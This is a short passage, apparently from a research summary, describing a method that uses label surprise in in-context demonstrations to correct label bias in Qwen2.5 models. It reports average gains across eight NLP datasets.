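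surprise = −log p(label | text of the demonstration, earlier demonstrations).

An unexpected label shifts the model's expectations more than a label it had predicted. A small network, trained on labelled examples, uses how unexpected each label in the sequence was to compute a correction for each possible label. Averaged over eight datasets, including RTE and MNLI, the correction improved on ordinary prompting by 4.6% for Qwen2.5 3B and 3.5% for the 7B model. Because the network learns from correct labels, it can keep a skew that helps to predict them while correcting other skews.
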